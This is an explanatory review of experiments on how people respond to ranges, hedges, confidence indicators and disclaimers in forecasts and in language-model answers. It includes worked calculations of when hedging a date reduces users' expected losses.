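In one study, some people read that a statistical model predicted 45 total points in an American football game. Others read the same prediction, along with a 75% chance that the total would be between 30 and 60. Both groups then chose whether to submit the model's prediction or their own, and could earn a bonus for accuracy.

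Adding the range made people slightly more likely to use the advice. Use rose in 11 of the 12 studies, and the increase was statistically significant in seven. In the largest sports study, the share of choices that went to the model rose from 30.4% to 33.1%. In the study of survey answers, it rose from 34.8% to just under 41%, and a 95% range worked no better or worse than a narrower 75% range.

Two of the studies measured how far people moved their own guesses, using

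weight of advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess).

Suppose someone first guesses that the library will reopen on 20 June, hears an adviser say 10 June, and settles on 15 June. They moved five of the ten days towards the advice, so the advice has a weight of 0.5. In the COVID-19 study, a range raised the average weight from 0.48 to 0.52. People in that study predicted the number of deaths by a fixed date, 1 August 2020, rather than the date of an event.

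Gaertig and Simmons found that the effect came mostly from people whose own guess fell outside the range. In the COVID-19 study, adding a range raised the weight these people gave the advice from 0.49 to 0.56, but lowered it from 0.43 to 0.37 among people whose guess was inside the range. The range seems to work partly as a check on the reader's guess. Given the forecast "10 June, and a 75% chance of 7–13 June", someone who had guessed 20 June would have a reason to reconsider, while someone who had guessed 12 June might feel free to keep that guess.

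Ranges also seem to make advice more credible. In the study of survey answers, people rated the adviser's best guesses as more accurate when the same guesses came with a range. The average rating was 5.37 out of 9 without a range, 5.67 with a 75% range, and 5.77 with a 95% range.

This is useful when the advice is good. The statistical models usually beat the participants, so people who followed the models tended to do better. But a range can also make bad advice more persuasive. In a baseball study where the adviser's guesses were random, adding a range still raised the share of choices in which people went with the adviser from 31.1% to 35.4%.

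### Caveats in words and in numbers

Gaertig and Simmons's later studies used only numerical ranges. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues compared numerical ranges with verbal statements of uncertainty in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). In their first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. The unemployment text estimated that 1,484,000 people were unemployed. One group saw only that number, another also saw a minimum of 1,413,000 and a maximum of 1,555,000, and a third read that the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower".

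Across the three topics, people's average trust in the number was 4.52 out of 7 without a caveat, 4.31 with a range and 3.51 with the verbal caveat. The difference between the range and no caveat was not statistically significant. Only the verbal caveat reduced trust in the people who wrote the report, and the drop was small, from 4.55 to 4.19.

When the researchers combined four experiments, ranges reduced trust in the number by only about 0.15 standard deviations, while verbal caveats reduced it by 0.55. The effects on trust in the source were smaller, at 0.03 for ranges and 0.21 for verbal caveats.

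The two caveats differed in how much information they gave, as well as in whether they used words or numbers. The range implied an error of at most 5% either way, while "somewhat higher or lower" left the size of the error open. The second experiment gives some reason to doubt that this difference in information explains the result. It varied the wording from "slightly" to "a lot" higher or lower, and also halved and doubled the range. Neither change much affected how uncertain people thought the number was, and the verbal caveats still reduced trust in the number more than the ranges did.

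The words "estimated" and "around" hardly worked as caveats. Readers did not see "an estimated 116,000" or "around 101,000" as significantly more uncertain than the number alone. They might also overlook the "around" in "around 10 June", even though it could mean any of several days.

The researchers also ran an experiment on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers of a real article about unemployment, which had risen to 3.9%. Readers who also saw the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%" thought the figure was slightly more uncertain, but they did not trust it significantly less. They trusted the statisticians about as much as other readers did.

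All these numbers were about the past or present. Ranges slightly reduced trust in published figures but made forecasts more persuasive. One reason could be that people already know a football score is uncertain before the match, but may assume an official unemployment figure is exact until they read a caveat.

### Why "certain" can sound weaker than nothing

Admitting doubt can reduce trust, but claiming certainty can also make a speaker seem less confident. Teigen and Juanchich (2024), in *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?*, compared claims of certainty with plain statements in nine studies with 2,784 participants. In one study, Alfred says that the distance between two towns is 50 miles, and Bruno says he is "certain that the distance" between two other towns is 50 miles. When asked who seemed more confident, 58% of participants chose Alfred.

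Teigen and Juanchich suggest that people don't usually mention certainty unless there is some doubt. Someone would normally say "I am certain it is raining" only if somebody disputed it. Saying "I am certain" also draws attention to the speaker's judgment, whereas "it is raining" sounds like a fact. This fits van Elswyk's view that a flat statement already signals that the speaker knows it.

People often responded better to "it is certain" than to "I am certain". In one study, a political scientist said it was certain that a candidate would win, and 70% of people thought this expert was more likely to be right than one who made a plain prediction about another election. When different participants saw the same prediction with "I am certain", the share fell to 42%. But when the statements were about the distance between towns, most people thought the plain statement was more confident than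 the one with "it is certain".

Expressing certainty about a number can also lead people to interpret it less exactly. When a speaker said that an aircraft could travel 1,500 miles without refuelling, 16% of people took this to mean at least 1,500 miles. When another speaker said that this was certain, 32% did. The word "certain" is supposed to change only the speaker's commitment, but it also changed how some people understood the claim.

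The only example involving time was a warm-up question. Participants compared "The child will recover in two days" with the same sentence beginning "I am certain that". About half (51%) said the two meant the same thing. Participants weren't asked which sounded more confident, so the result isn't evidence that "certain" would weaken a forecast of a date or duration.

These studies also tested a hedge like one a chatbot might write. In one version, Bruno said that he thought the distance was 50 miles but was not certain. Only one of 109 people thought he was more confident than Alfred. But when people learned that both men were wrong by ten miles, they rated Bruno's hedged estimate as more correct, at 4.47 out of 7 compared with 2.67 for Alfred's.

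People may show the same leniency toward an adviser who hedged a date that turns out to be wrong. This helps the adviser's reputation, but not a reader who went to the library on the wrong day.

### Why the results seem to conflict

Some of these studies suggest that people prefer precision, and others that they welcome uncertainty. The findings differ partly because the researchers gave people different tasks.

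| Source | What the numbers or predictions concerned | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Association for Psychological Science | Distances, prices | Judged confidence, chose whose advice to use |
| Løhre and Teigen | Climate change and other future outcomes | Matched ranges with levels of confidence |
| Løhre and colleagues | Temperature, sea level | Said which range was more certain |
| Teigen and colleagues | Lava flows, floods, water levels | Rated forecasts after the outcome |
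| Gaertig and Simmons | Sports scores, COVID-19 deaths, survey answers | Used or rejected advice, with a bonus for accuracy |
| *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* | Unemployment, migration, tigers, temperature | Rated uncertainty and trust |
| Teigen and Juanchich | Distances, sea level, aircraft range, winners of games and elections | Judged confidence, accuracy and trustworthiness |

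Løhre and colleagues found that wide ranges seem uncertain, while Gaertig and Simmons found that ranges make advice more persuasive. The climate forecasts in Løhre and colleagues' study had no best guess or stated probability, so a wider range gave people less information. Gaertig and Simmons kept the best guess and added a range with a probability, so people lost no information. Their result therefore supports "10 June, with a 75% chance of 7–13 June" over "10 June" alone. It doesn't show that people would prefer "7–13 June" or "June" to "10 June".

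An adviser can satisfy the preference for exact numbers and still express uncertainty, for example by suggesting $63 and adding that the price is probably between $55 and $70. The exact number makes the adviser seem confident, and the range shows that the adviser has considered the uncertainty.

Wording explains some of the other differences. "Not sure" made advisers less popular, and "could be somewhat higher or lower" reduced trust in a statistic, but numerical ranges did little or no harm in either set of studies. Together, these results suggest that readers would be more likely to accept a date if it came with a numerical range, and less likely to if it were worded as "10 June, but I'm not sure".

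How far this applies to chatbots depends on whether the user already has a guess in mind. In Gaertig and Simmons's studies, all participants made their own guess before seeing the advice, and the range mostly influenced those whose guess fell outside it. Someone who asks a chatbot when the library will reopen may have no guess to compare with the answer.

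## How do users respond to hedged answers from language models?

Suppose a chatbot answers, "I'm not sure, but I think the library reopens on 10 June." The hedge may make readers trust the date less and be less likely to accept it. Readers presumably want better decision accuracy, meaning that they make the right choice more often. A hedge doesn't help with that if it makes them reject right and wrong dates equally often.

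*"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of how people respond to hedged answers from language models, using medical questions. Some hedges were in the first person, as in the title, and others were impersonal ("there is an uncertainty, but..."). The first-person hedge made people rely less on wrong answers, and the impersonal hedge was less effective, according to *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), which adapted the study's measures for its own experiment.

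One possible reason is that the two hedges suggest different sources of doubt. "I'm not sure" means that the speaker might be wrong, so it makes sense to ask someone else. "There is an uncertainty" could mean that doctors disagree, in which case the chatbot's answer may be as good as any. Similarly, "I'm not sure it's 10 June" gives the user a reason to check the council's website, while "the date is uncertain" could mean that the council hasn't decided.

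### Does a hedge change how likely an answer seems?

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well readers can judge a model's accuracy from its text alone. In the main experiments, 301 people in the United States each read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers chose many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50–63% of the time.

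Readers overestimated the models' accuracy when the models explained their answers in their usual style. For GPT-3.5, readers' estimates differed from the true accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points, compared with 10 points for the model's internal probabilities. Readers were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring about 0.59 to 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, while the models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78. The internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' errors that readers couldn't get from the explanations.

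Another 179 participants saw explanations that began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Their estimates rose with both the confidence of the wording and the length of the explanation. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, and some answers had no explanation. People were no better at spotting errors with longer explanations, scoring 0.54 with long ones and 0.57 with none. By analogy, a date at the end of a long deep-research report may seem more reliable than the same date on its own, even if the extra text gives no reason to prefer that day.

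Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's internal confidence. They kept only the ratings where the two already matched, such as those where "I am not sure" accompanied an answer with a low internal probability. In this subset, readers' scores for telling right answers from wrong ones rose to 0.69 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and to 0.65 for PaLM 2. For GPT-3.5, the average error in readers' estimates fell from 26 points to 15.

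These figures may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, GPT-3.5's readers scored 0.65 instead of 0.69, which is still better than the original 0.59. The instruction to sound unsure also sometimes changed the argument. In one physics question, GPT-3.5 had chosen option A, but its short, unsure explanation ended by stating that the correct answer was D, which would make readers doubt the answer even without a hedge. In a further experiment with 81 people, the models reworded their original explanations, which avoided much of this problem, and the results were similar.

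A developer can also leave the answer unchanged and show the model's confidence beside it. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested this with 5,151 American users of AI chatbots. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some saw a high- or low-confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), or wording that suggested high or low confidence. Others saw only source icons or no indicator.

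Confidence indicators made little difference to how accurate people thought an answer was. On average, people rated accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 when the indicator was high and 3.62 when it was low. They rated right answers at 3.78 and wrong answers at 3.63, a difference of about the same size. Even with a low-confidence indicator, people typically thought the answer was more accurate than inaccurate.

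After Warren and colleagues revealed whether the answer was right, correctness had a very large effect on trust, while the type of indicator no longer had a significant one. The level of confidence still mattered slightly. Across right and wrong answers, trust fell by an average of 0.57 points after a high-confidence indicator and 0.41 after a low-confidence one. The researchers suggest that people judge confident errors especially harshly because the indicator led them to expect a correct answer. However, participants didn't have to use the answers, so the experiment measured their impressions, not whether they would accept the answers.

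### What does "85% confident" mean?

Disagreement about what a confidence percentage means may be part of the problem. Before the experiment, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people and showed them designs that included an 85% confidence figure. Some took the percentage as the probability that the response was correct. Others thought it was the share of the response that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One person took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several people switched between interpretations during the interview.

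These readings lead to different behaviour. Somebody who takes 85% as a probability expects about one such answer in seven to be wrong, while somebody who thinks the chatbot has verified the answer has no reason to check it. Attaching the figure to a single date removes some ambiguity, because 10 June can't be partly accurate in the way a long response can. Users still wouldn't know whether the chatbot had checked the date or only estimated its own reliability.

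Most of the interviewees preferred percentages to labels because numbers seemed more exact. In the experiment, however, people initially trusted answers with percentages slightly less than those with confidence labels. These results are compatible, since people can find a number more useful and still trust the answer less because of it. Eight interviews are too few to establish how common each view is.

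### Do people accept fewer hedged answers?

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, measured acceptance more directly. Participants saw a difficult geography question, such as what the capital of Kiribati is, and only the start of a model's response ("I think it's..."), so they had only the wording to judge. They then chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer.

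The researchers recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese, and each person did half the task in English. People relied on confident wording 66% of the time in English across all three groups, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. The same people also relied more on hedged wording in Japanese than in English.

Readers of the Japanese answers partly ignored the hedges. Rathi and colleagues attribute this to Japanese speakers hedging more often, so that listeners learn less from each hedge. When asked to express its confidence, GPT-4o also hedged more in Japanese, where 59% of its expressions were weak ones like "I think", whereas in English almost all were moderate or strong. A developer who counted hedges without allowing for how readers treat them might conclude that the Japanese answers were safer.

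Rathi and colleagues also combined these rates with the models' errors on exam questions. When GPT-4o sounded highly confident in English, it was wrong 11.3% of the time. If people rely on such answers 66% of the time, the chance that a confident answer is wrong and the reader relies on it is

0.66 × 11.3% ≈ 7.5%.

In Japanese, the same calculation gives 0.79 × 14.9%, or about 11.7%. Both figures assume that people rely on wrong answers as often as right ones. That is true when they can't see the answer, but less likely when they can and it looks implausible. The calculation also leaves out answers with no expression of confidence, the kind models usually give. Rathi and colleagues note that people tend to rely on these even more than on confident ones, much as a plain statement about a distance sounded more confident than "I am certain".

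### Marking the uncertain words

Readers can't tell from a hedge at the start of an answer which part is doubtful. Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether marking uncertainty in more detail would help. They recruited 192 Americans who had university degrees and didn't work in medicine, and gave each one eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, four right and four wrong. Participants could open links or search the web before giving their own answers.

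The participants were split evenly into four groups. The control group saw no uncertainty information, and the second group saw one bar for the whole answer. The third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a percentage for each. The fourth saw red shading behind individual words, darker for words the model had given a lower probability.

Shading the words made people agree with the model 73% of the time, compared with 67% in the control group. Neither of the other displays changed agreement significantly. People in all four groups reported about the same confidence in the model's answers.

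The study can't show that more detail was the cause, because the displays also looked very different and their numbers came from different methods. The shading used the probabilities of individual words, while the other two displays used percentages the model gave when asked. A word can have a low probability because several synonyms would fit, whether or not the claim is true. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that each level of detail needs its own method and design. This is reasonable for testing realistic displays, but it makes it hard to tell why one worked differently.

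Marking individual words could in principle be useful for a date. If only the "10" in "10 June" were shaded, readers could see that only the day was uncertain. The medical questions didn't include such a case, and nobody knows whether readers would interpret the shading that way.

### Why better warnings didn't lead to better decisions

Despite the changes in agreement, the groups in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment were about equally accurate, at 62–66%. The shading increased estimated agreement with right answers from 83% to 89%, but also with wrong answers from 52% to 57%. Half of the answers were wrong, so the extra errors cancelled out almost all of the benefit.

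People who saw the diagram of arguments clicked on a link for an estimated 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the control group, and they searched the web less often. They also became less confident in their own answers. The researchers suggest that the diagram may have helped people judge the answer without outside sources. But accuracy didn't improve, so it's at least as plausible that the diagram made people feel they had already checked the answer, and they did less actual checking as a result.

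Steyvers and colleagues found that wording matched to the model's confidence helped people recognise doubtful answers but didn't improve their decisions. In the multiple-choice experiments, people also had to choose an answer themselves, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. People couldn't look anything up and mostly didn't know the subject, so recognising a doubtful answer didn't help them find a better one.

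A hedged answer about a library's reopening date could lead a user to call the council and check. When users can't check the date, as with a future military strike, a hedge could still help by persuading them not to plan around that day. A multiple-choice test doesn't measure this benefit because it requires an answer.

### What happens when hedges appear only on wrong answers?

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested hedges in a task where people could reject an answer. They used recordings of people solving puzzles with GPT-4.1. The person (the Helper) could see a target pattern of four pieces. The model (the Worker) could see 24 similar pieces but not the target. If the Helper asked for the pink spiral piece and there were two of them, the Worker might choose the wrong one. In the recordings used here, the Helper couldn't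 see the board, so only the Worker's message could reveal the mistake.

In the experiment, 210 people in Britain took the Helper's side and read these exchanges up to a message from the Worker. They estimated the probability that the Worker had placed the right piece and rated how confident the message sounded. They then chose to accept the move, undo it, ask the Worker to explain, or give a more specific instruction. Their choices didn't change the recorded game. The Worker had placed the right piece only about 36% of the time.

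Each person saw one of five versions, with 41 to 43 people per version. The first group read the original messages, which were often vague or repeated the Helper's words. The second group's messages also included a precise description of the piece the Worker had placed. For the third group, the researchers added a hedge to the description on about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. They could do this only because they knew which moves were wrong. The fourth group saw the same kind of hedge, placed according to the model's own uncertainty. The fifth group read the original messages and could also see the board.

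| What people saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 points |
| With description | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 points |
| With description and hedges on wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 points |
| With description and hedges based on the model's uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 points |
| Original message and visible board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 points |

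With the original messages, people accepted wrong moves almost as often as right ones. The description alone helped considerably, because people knew which piece the Helper wanted and could compare it with the one the Worker described. The description had no effect on how confident the Worker sounded (85.7 out of 100, compared with 85.5 for the original messages). This differs from the studies in which exact numbers made human advisers seem more confident, although the Worker's original messages already sounded confident.

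Adding hedges to wrong moves further reduced how often people accepted them, from 59% with the description alone to 34% on the moves that received a hedge. Acceptance of right moves fell from 79% to 74%, which wasn't a significant change. People who saw these hedges distinguished right moves from wrong ones about as well as people who could see the board.

Acceptance of wrong moves without a hedge also fell, from 51% to 37%. The researchers don't explain this result, but seeing some hedges may have made people more careful about other moves. If so, hedging helped with unhedged claims too, at least when the hedges were reliable.

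### Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty

A real chatbot can't use the researchers' method, because it would need to know which of its answers were wrong. Poelitz and colleagues therefore asked GPT-4.1 separately for the probability that each of the 24 pieces was the intended one. They added a hedge when the probability was spread widely enough across the pieces.

Of the 42 moves that received these hedges, 29 (69%) were wrong. About 64% of all the moves were wrong, so hedging at random would have done nearly as well. On the moves used in the experiment, the probability the model gave to the piece it had placed was also no better than chance at telling right moves from wrong ones, with a score of 0.5.

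The model's hedges sounded as uncertain as the ones the researchers had placed, but people made much worse use of them. Acceptance fell from 57% to 41% on hedged wrong moves, which wasn't statistically significant, and from 87% to 49% on hedged right moves. The second drop comes from just 13 moves, and the researchers report it without a significance test. On wrong moves that the model failed to hedge, acceptance rose slightly, from 56% to 62%. People may have taken the missing hedge as reassurance, but the difference is too small to show that they did.

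The experiment shows that the model's own hedges were much less useful than hedges placed only on wrong moves. With the model's own hedges, the gap between acceptance of right and wrong moves was 27 percentage points smaller. The experiment doesn't establish that the model's hedges were worse than none, because overall acceptance and people's ability to tell right moves from wrong ones didn't differ significantly between the model's hedges and the description alone.

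One reason for the poor placement is that a model can give a wrong answer with high confidence. When Poelitz and colleagues replayed recorded instructions with several similar pieces on the board, errors rose from 19% to 50%, but the model's stated uncertainty hardly changed. The model often moved most of its probability to one wrong piece instead of spreading it over the similar ones. A chatbot could similarly confuse the reopening of one library branch with that of another and give the wrong date with high confidence. A system that hedged only when the model's confidence was low would leave that date unhedged.

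A company that chose the messages users liked most would have chosen the ones that led to the most accepted errors. People who read the original messages couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones, but they rated the interaction the smoothest, at 4.08 out of 5. The group with well-placed hedges rated it 3.29, and the group with a visible board rated it 3.00.

### How accurately must hedges be placed?

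A simple calculation shows why placement matters so much. Suppose a hedge lowers acceptance of an answer by *d* percentage points, whether the answer is right or wrong. If the model hedges a share *h* of its wrong answers and a share *f* of its right ones, then

change in the gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers = *d* × (*h* − *f*).

If a model hedges right and wrong answers equally often, the gap between how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones doesn't change, however strongly they react to a hedge. In the puzzle experiment, about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones carried a hedge, and a hedge lowered acceptance of a move by about 25 points. The gap should therefore have grown by half of that, or 12.5 points. It grew by about 16, probably because people also became more careful about the wrong moves without a hedge.

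Poelitz and colleagues also tested how well newer models' uncertainty could be used to decide where to hedge, using a wider set of recorded instructions. If GPT-5.5 hedged whenever its uncertainty was above its median, it would hedge 68% of its wrong placements and 41% of its right ones. With the same 25-point effect, the gap would grow by about 7 points. GPT-4.1 would hedge 57% of its wrong placements and 46% of its right ones, and the gap would grow by less than 3 points.

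Models' unprompted hedges have a similar problem. The figures from *Wrong with Confidence* imply that the models hedged about 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones. If each hedge made a 25-point difference, the gap between right and wrong answers would grow by about 3.5 points.

A hedge can lead people to reject right answers too, so a bigger gap doesn't always mean better decisions overall. If rejecting a right answer is as bad as accepting a wrong one, hedging improves decisions only when more than half of the hedged answers are wrong. Under the median rule, 53% of GPT-4.1's hedged placements would be wrong, so the hedges would help very slightly. For GPT-5.5, the figure is 45%, so they would do slightly more harm than good. GPT-5.5 made fewer errors, so it had more right answers that a badly placed hedge could lead people to reject.

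The two mistakes usually have different costs. If accepting a wrong answer is *k* times as bad as rejecting a right one, a hedge is worthwhile when the share of hedged answers that are wrong is greater than

1 / (1 + *k*).

Suppose that booking a removal van on the wrong day is four times as bad as ignoring the right date and phoning the library. The threshold for hedging is then a 20% chance of error, which even GPT-5.5's rule would easily pass. A date with a 12% chance of being right has an 88% chance of being wrong, so it deserves a hedge by any of these standards, but it is difficult to know that its chance of being right is only 12%.

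This calculation assumes that hedges affect right and wrong answers equally. In the puzzle experiment, the model's own hedges seemed to reduce acceptance of right moves more than of wrong ones. If that pattern is real, hedges need to be placed even more accurately than the formula suggests.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments varied hedging and specificity independently. Villavicencio and colleagues changed how finely the display marked uncertainty but kept the answers the same. Poelitz and colleagues came closest, with groups that saw vague messages, precise messages, and precise messages with hedges. No group saw vague messages with hedges, so the results can't show whether a hedge has the same effect on a vague claim as on a precise one.

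Their precise messages described the piece, which made it easier to check a move the Worker had already made without making that move any less likely to be right. By contrast, changing "June" to "10 June" makes the claim less likely to be true, and the reader often can't check it.

An experiment on dates would need all four combinations. The probabilities below are the ones from the library example.

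| Answer | Chance that the date or month is right | What it would help to test |
|---|---|---|
| "The library reopens on 10 June." | 12% | How much people believe an unhedged day |
| "I'm not sure, but I think it reopens on 10 June." | 12% | Whether the hedge lowers belief in that day |
| "The library reopens in June." | 80% | What people do when no day is named |
| "I'm not sure, but I think it reopens in June." | 80% | Whether a hedge makes people reject a claim that is probably true |

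The researchers would assign people to these versions at random and use many questions with known answers. Afterwards, they would ask everyone the same questions, such as how likely 10 June is and how likely June is, rather than compare how often people accept each answer. That comparison would be misleading because people ought to accept "June" more often than "10 June". Participants could then choose whether to book something for 10 June, wait, or pay a small amount to check the date, with a bonus that depended on the outcome.

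Interpreting the results would also require a benchmark for how much probability each group should give 10 June. People who read only "June" have no reason to favour the 10th, so they should give it about 80% divided by 30 days, or 2.7%. People who read "I'm not sure, but I think it reopens on 10 June" have been given a best guess, so they should give that day a higher probability. The hedge would have worked if they said 12%, but 60% would still be far too confident, even if people who saw the unhedged date said 90%.

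## Does a caveat reduce the harm of a specific date?

A specific date can do harm in at least four ways. Someone may act on a wrong date and miss a deadline. People's later estimates may shift towards the date, even if they doubt it. Others may repeat the date and leave out the caveat. And a date that turns out to be right by luck may make people trust a chatbot more than they should.

A caveat could help with each of these. The evidence ranges from randomised experiments to a few newspaper headlines, and very little of it concerns calendar dates. The experiments used diagnoses, quantities, quiz questions and coin flips, so applying their results to dates is an inference.

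### What a wrong deadline costs

Suppose a chatbot tells people that a form is due on 30 April, and that dates like this one are right 60% of the time. Missing the real deadline costs 1,000 and looking it up costs 20. Assume that every wrong date causes a miss and that checking always finds the right date. Someone who doesn't check then loses 0.4 × 1,000 = 400 on average, while someone who checks loses only the 20. If a share *c* of users check,

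expected loss = 20*c* + 400(1 − *c*) = 400 − 380*c*.

Under these assumptions, a caveat reduces the expected loss only by getting more users to check the date. The expected loss per user is 324 if 20% check and 96 if 80% do, so a caveat that raised the share from 20% to 80% would reduce the loss by 228. If the caveat made everyone feel less sure but only the same 20% checked, the expected loss would stay at 324.

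The saving changes if the assumptions do.

| Case | Loss if 20% check | Loss if 80% check | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 324 | 96 | 228 |
| Checking finds the right date only 90% of the time | 332 | 128 | 204 |
| Half of the wrong dates are too early and cause no miss | 164 | 56 | 108 |
| The chatbot's date is right 99% of the time | 12 | 18 | −6 |

In the last case, checking costs more than it saves, because at these costs it is worthwhile only if the chance of error is above 2%. But an unnecessary check loses only 6 per user, while checking a doubtful date saves 228. If a developer couldn't tell the two kinds of date apart, adding a caveat to all of them would still produce a net saving as long as more than one date in 39 was doubtful.

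This is a good argument for caveats, but it depends on people continuing to respond to them. Users who see the same warning on every answer may stop reading it.

A caveat can also help someone who can't check. If the office is closed and filing two weeks early costs 50 but removes the risk of missing the deadline, a person who knows the date is doubtful can file early and avoid an expected loss of 400.

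Describing the uncertainty in more detail doesn't necessarily lead to more checking. With Villavicencio and colleagues' diagram of arguments, people opened links for 32% of questions instead of 56%. If the same shares of people checked the filing deadline, the diagram would raise the expected loss from about 187 to 278.

People may also rely on a wrong answer when the right one is easy to find. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which an airline's chatbot gave misleading information while another part of the same website had the correct information. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but the tribunal held the airline responsible. The ruling was about responsibility, so it doesn't show whether a caveat would have sent the customer to the right page.

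### Does "AI can make mistakes" change what people do?

In the most direct test of a general disclaimer, *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases, each with two possible diagnoses. The students chose one, then read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other was correct. Some also saw a prominent warning, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The students could then change their answers.

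Students switched in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it. This result is less conclusive than the paper's title suggests, because the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59. The warning could have roughly halved or more than doubled the odds that a student would switch. Students also rarely followed ChatGPT even without the warning, so the warning could not have reduced their reliance much. The average weight of advice was only 0.15, compared with 0.30 in an earlier analysis of many advice studies.

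The cases were ambiguous by design, so the experiment couldn't show whether a warning helps people reject wrong advice in particular. It also measured changes of diagnosis, so a student who looked something up and then kept the original answer would have counted the same as one who ignored the advice.

Blanchard and colleagues reviewed studies of how people handle false information from chatbots and distinguished between doubting an answer, checking it, and relying on it, which the studies often conflate. Nearly all the studies measured reliance, and few measured doubt directly. The deadline calculation depends on checking, and a fall in reliance doesn't prove that anyone checked, because a user might ignore the date and guess another.

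General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures in the review. In one study, drawing people's attention to sources made them more sceptical of AI in general, but didn't significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites more favourable evidence that persistent disclaimers can reduce overreliance, although the effect varies between tasks and users.

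### A longer warning lowers trust

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether people respond better to more detailed information about risks. They showed 500 American adults five scripted chatbot conversations about health topics such as diabetes and loneliness. For 116 participants, the only warning was the line "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of the chat window.

The other 384 first read a series of cards. Each card described a risk of using language models, gave an example conversation, and explained what was wrong with the model's reply. Some participants read about general risks and others about risks specific to health. Some in each group also read about how language models work and why that leads to errors.

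The cards lowered trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a little under half a standard deviation (*d* = −0.45). Health-specific cards lowered trust more than general ones did (*d* = −0.26), while explaining how the models work had no clear effect.

The researchers had expected the cards to make people more confident about deciding when to use a language model. Average confidence was lower with the cards (3.85) than without them (3.97), but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

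The participants' written comments suggest why. Many wrote that people should be careful and verify important information, but few described what they would verify or how. Someone with a form to file needs a specific instruction, such as "check the date on the tax office's website", because "be careful" leaves them to work out what to do.

Participants also rated how comfortable they would be using a language model and a traditional search engine for each of five tasks, which comes closer to measuring whether they would check an answer. The cards shifted preferences towards search for medical questions (*d* = −0.29) and for help with managing a condition or impairment (*d* = −0.30), but hardly at all for emotional companionship. A filing deadline is more like a medical question than a conversation about loneliness, because the user wants a correct fact. A detailed warning might therefore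 push some people to look the date up, but participants only reported their preferences and didn't have to search for anything.

The study compared a long warning with a short one and had no condition without a warning, so it can't show whether "AI can make mistakes" has any effect on its own. Kiyak and colleagues compared a short warning with no warning and found no difference, but they studied different participants and measured a different outcome.

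The cards also required much more attention than an ordinary caveat. Participants had to wait five seconds on each card, then rate its importance and report whether they already knew the information. A person who asks a chatbot for one date is unlikely to do all this.

The lack of any gain in confidence may not be a failure. Among people who saw only the short disclaimer, those who knew least about language models trusted them most and felt surest about when to rely on them. If that confidence was misplaced, reducing it could be an improvement. The cards seemed to make people who knew more about AI more confident in their judgment. But Zhou and colleagues measured how confident people felt about their decisions without having them make any.

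### How often do answers carry a caveat?

Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, counted caveats in answers about mental health. They sent 41 models questions about 19 cases, such as a person with panic disorder or chronic insomnia. Each case had three versions, one each from the point of view of a clinician, a relative and the person concerned. The models gave 35,055 answers, and the researchers used another language model to check each one for a caveat.

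About 85% of the answers recommended consulting a professional, but only 11% included a disclaimer that the model was an AI, not a doctor, or not qualified to give medical advice. The 85% may be too high, because in a sample that people also coded, they found such a recommendation in 74% of answers, while the judge found one in 85%.

The rates depended on who seemed to be asking. Models recommended a professional in 95% of answers to relatives and patients and 66% of answers to clinicians. The disclaimer appeared in 14% of answers to relatives and patients and 6% of answers to clinicians. Its frequency also varied by model, with 21 models including it in fewer than 2% of answers and Qwen 3.5 Plus in 91%. Whether a user sees the disclaimer may depend more on the chatbot than on the risk in the question.

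A caveat that appears in 95% of answers can hardly help readers identify which answers are wrong. But "ask a doctor", unlike "I'm not a doctor", at least gives readers a way to check the answer.

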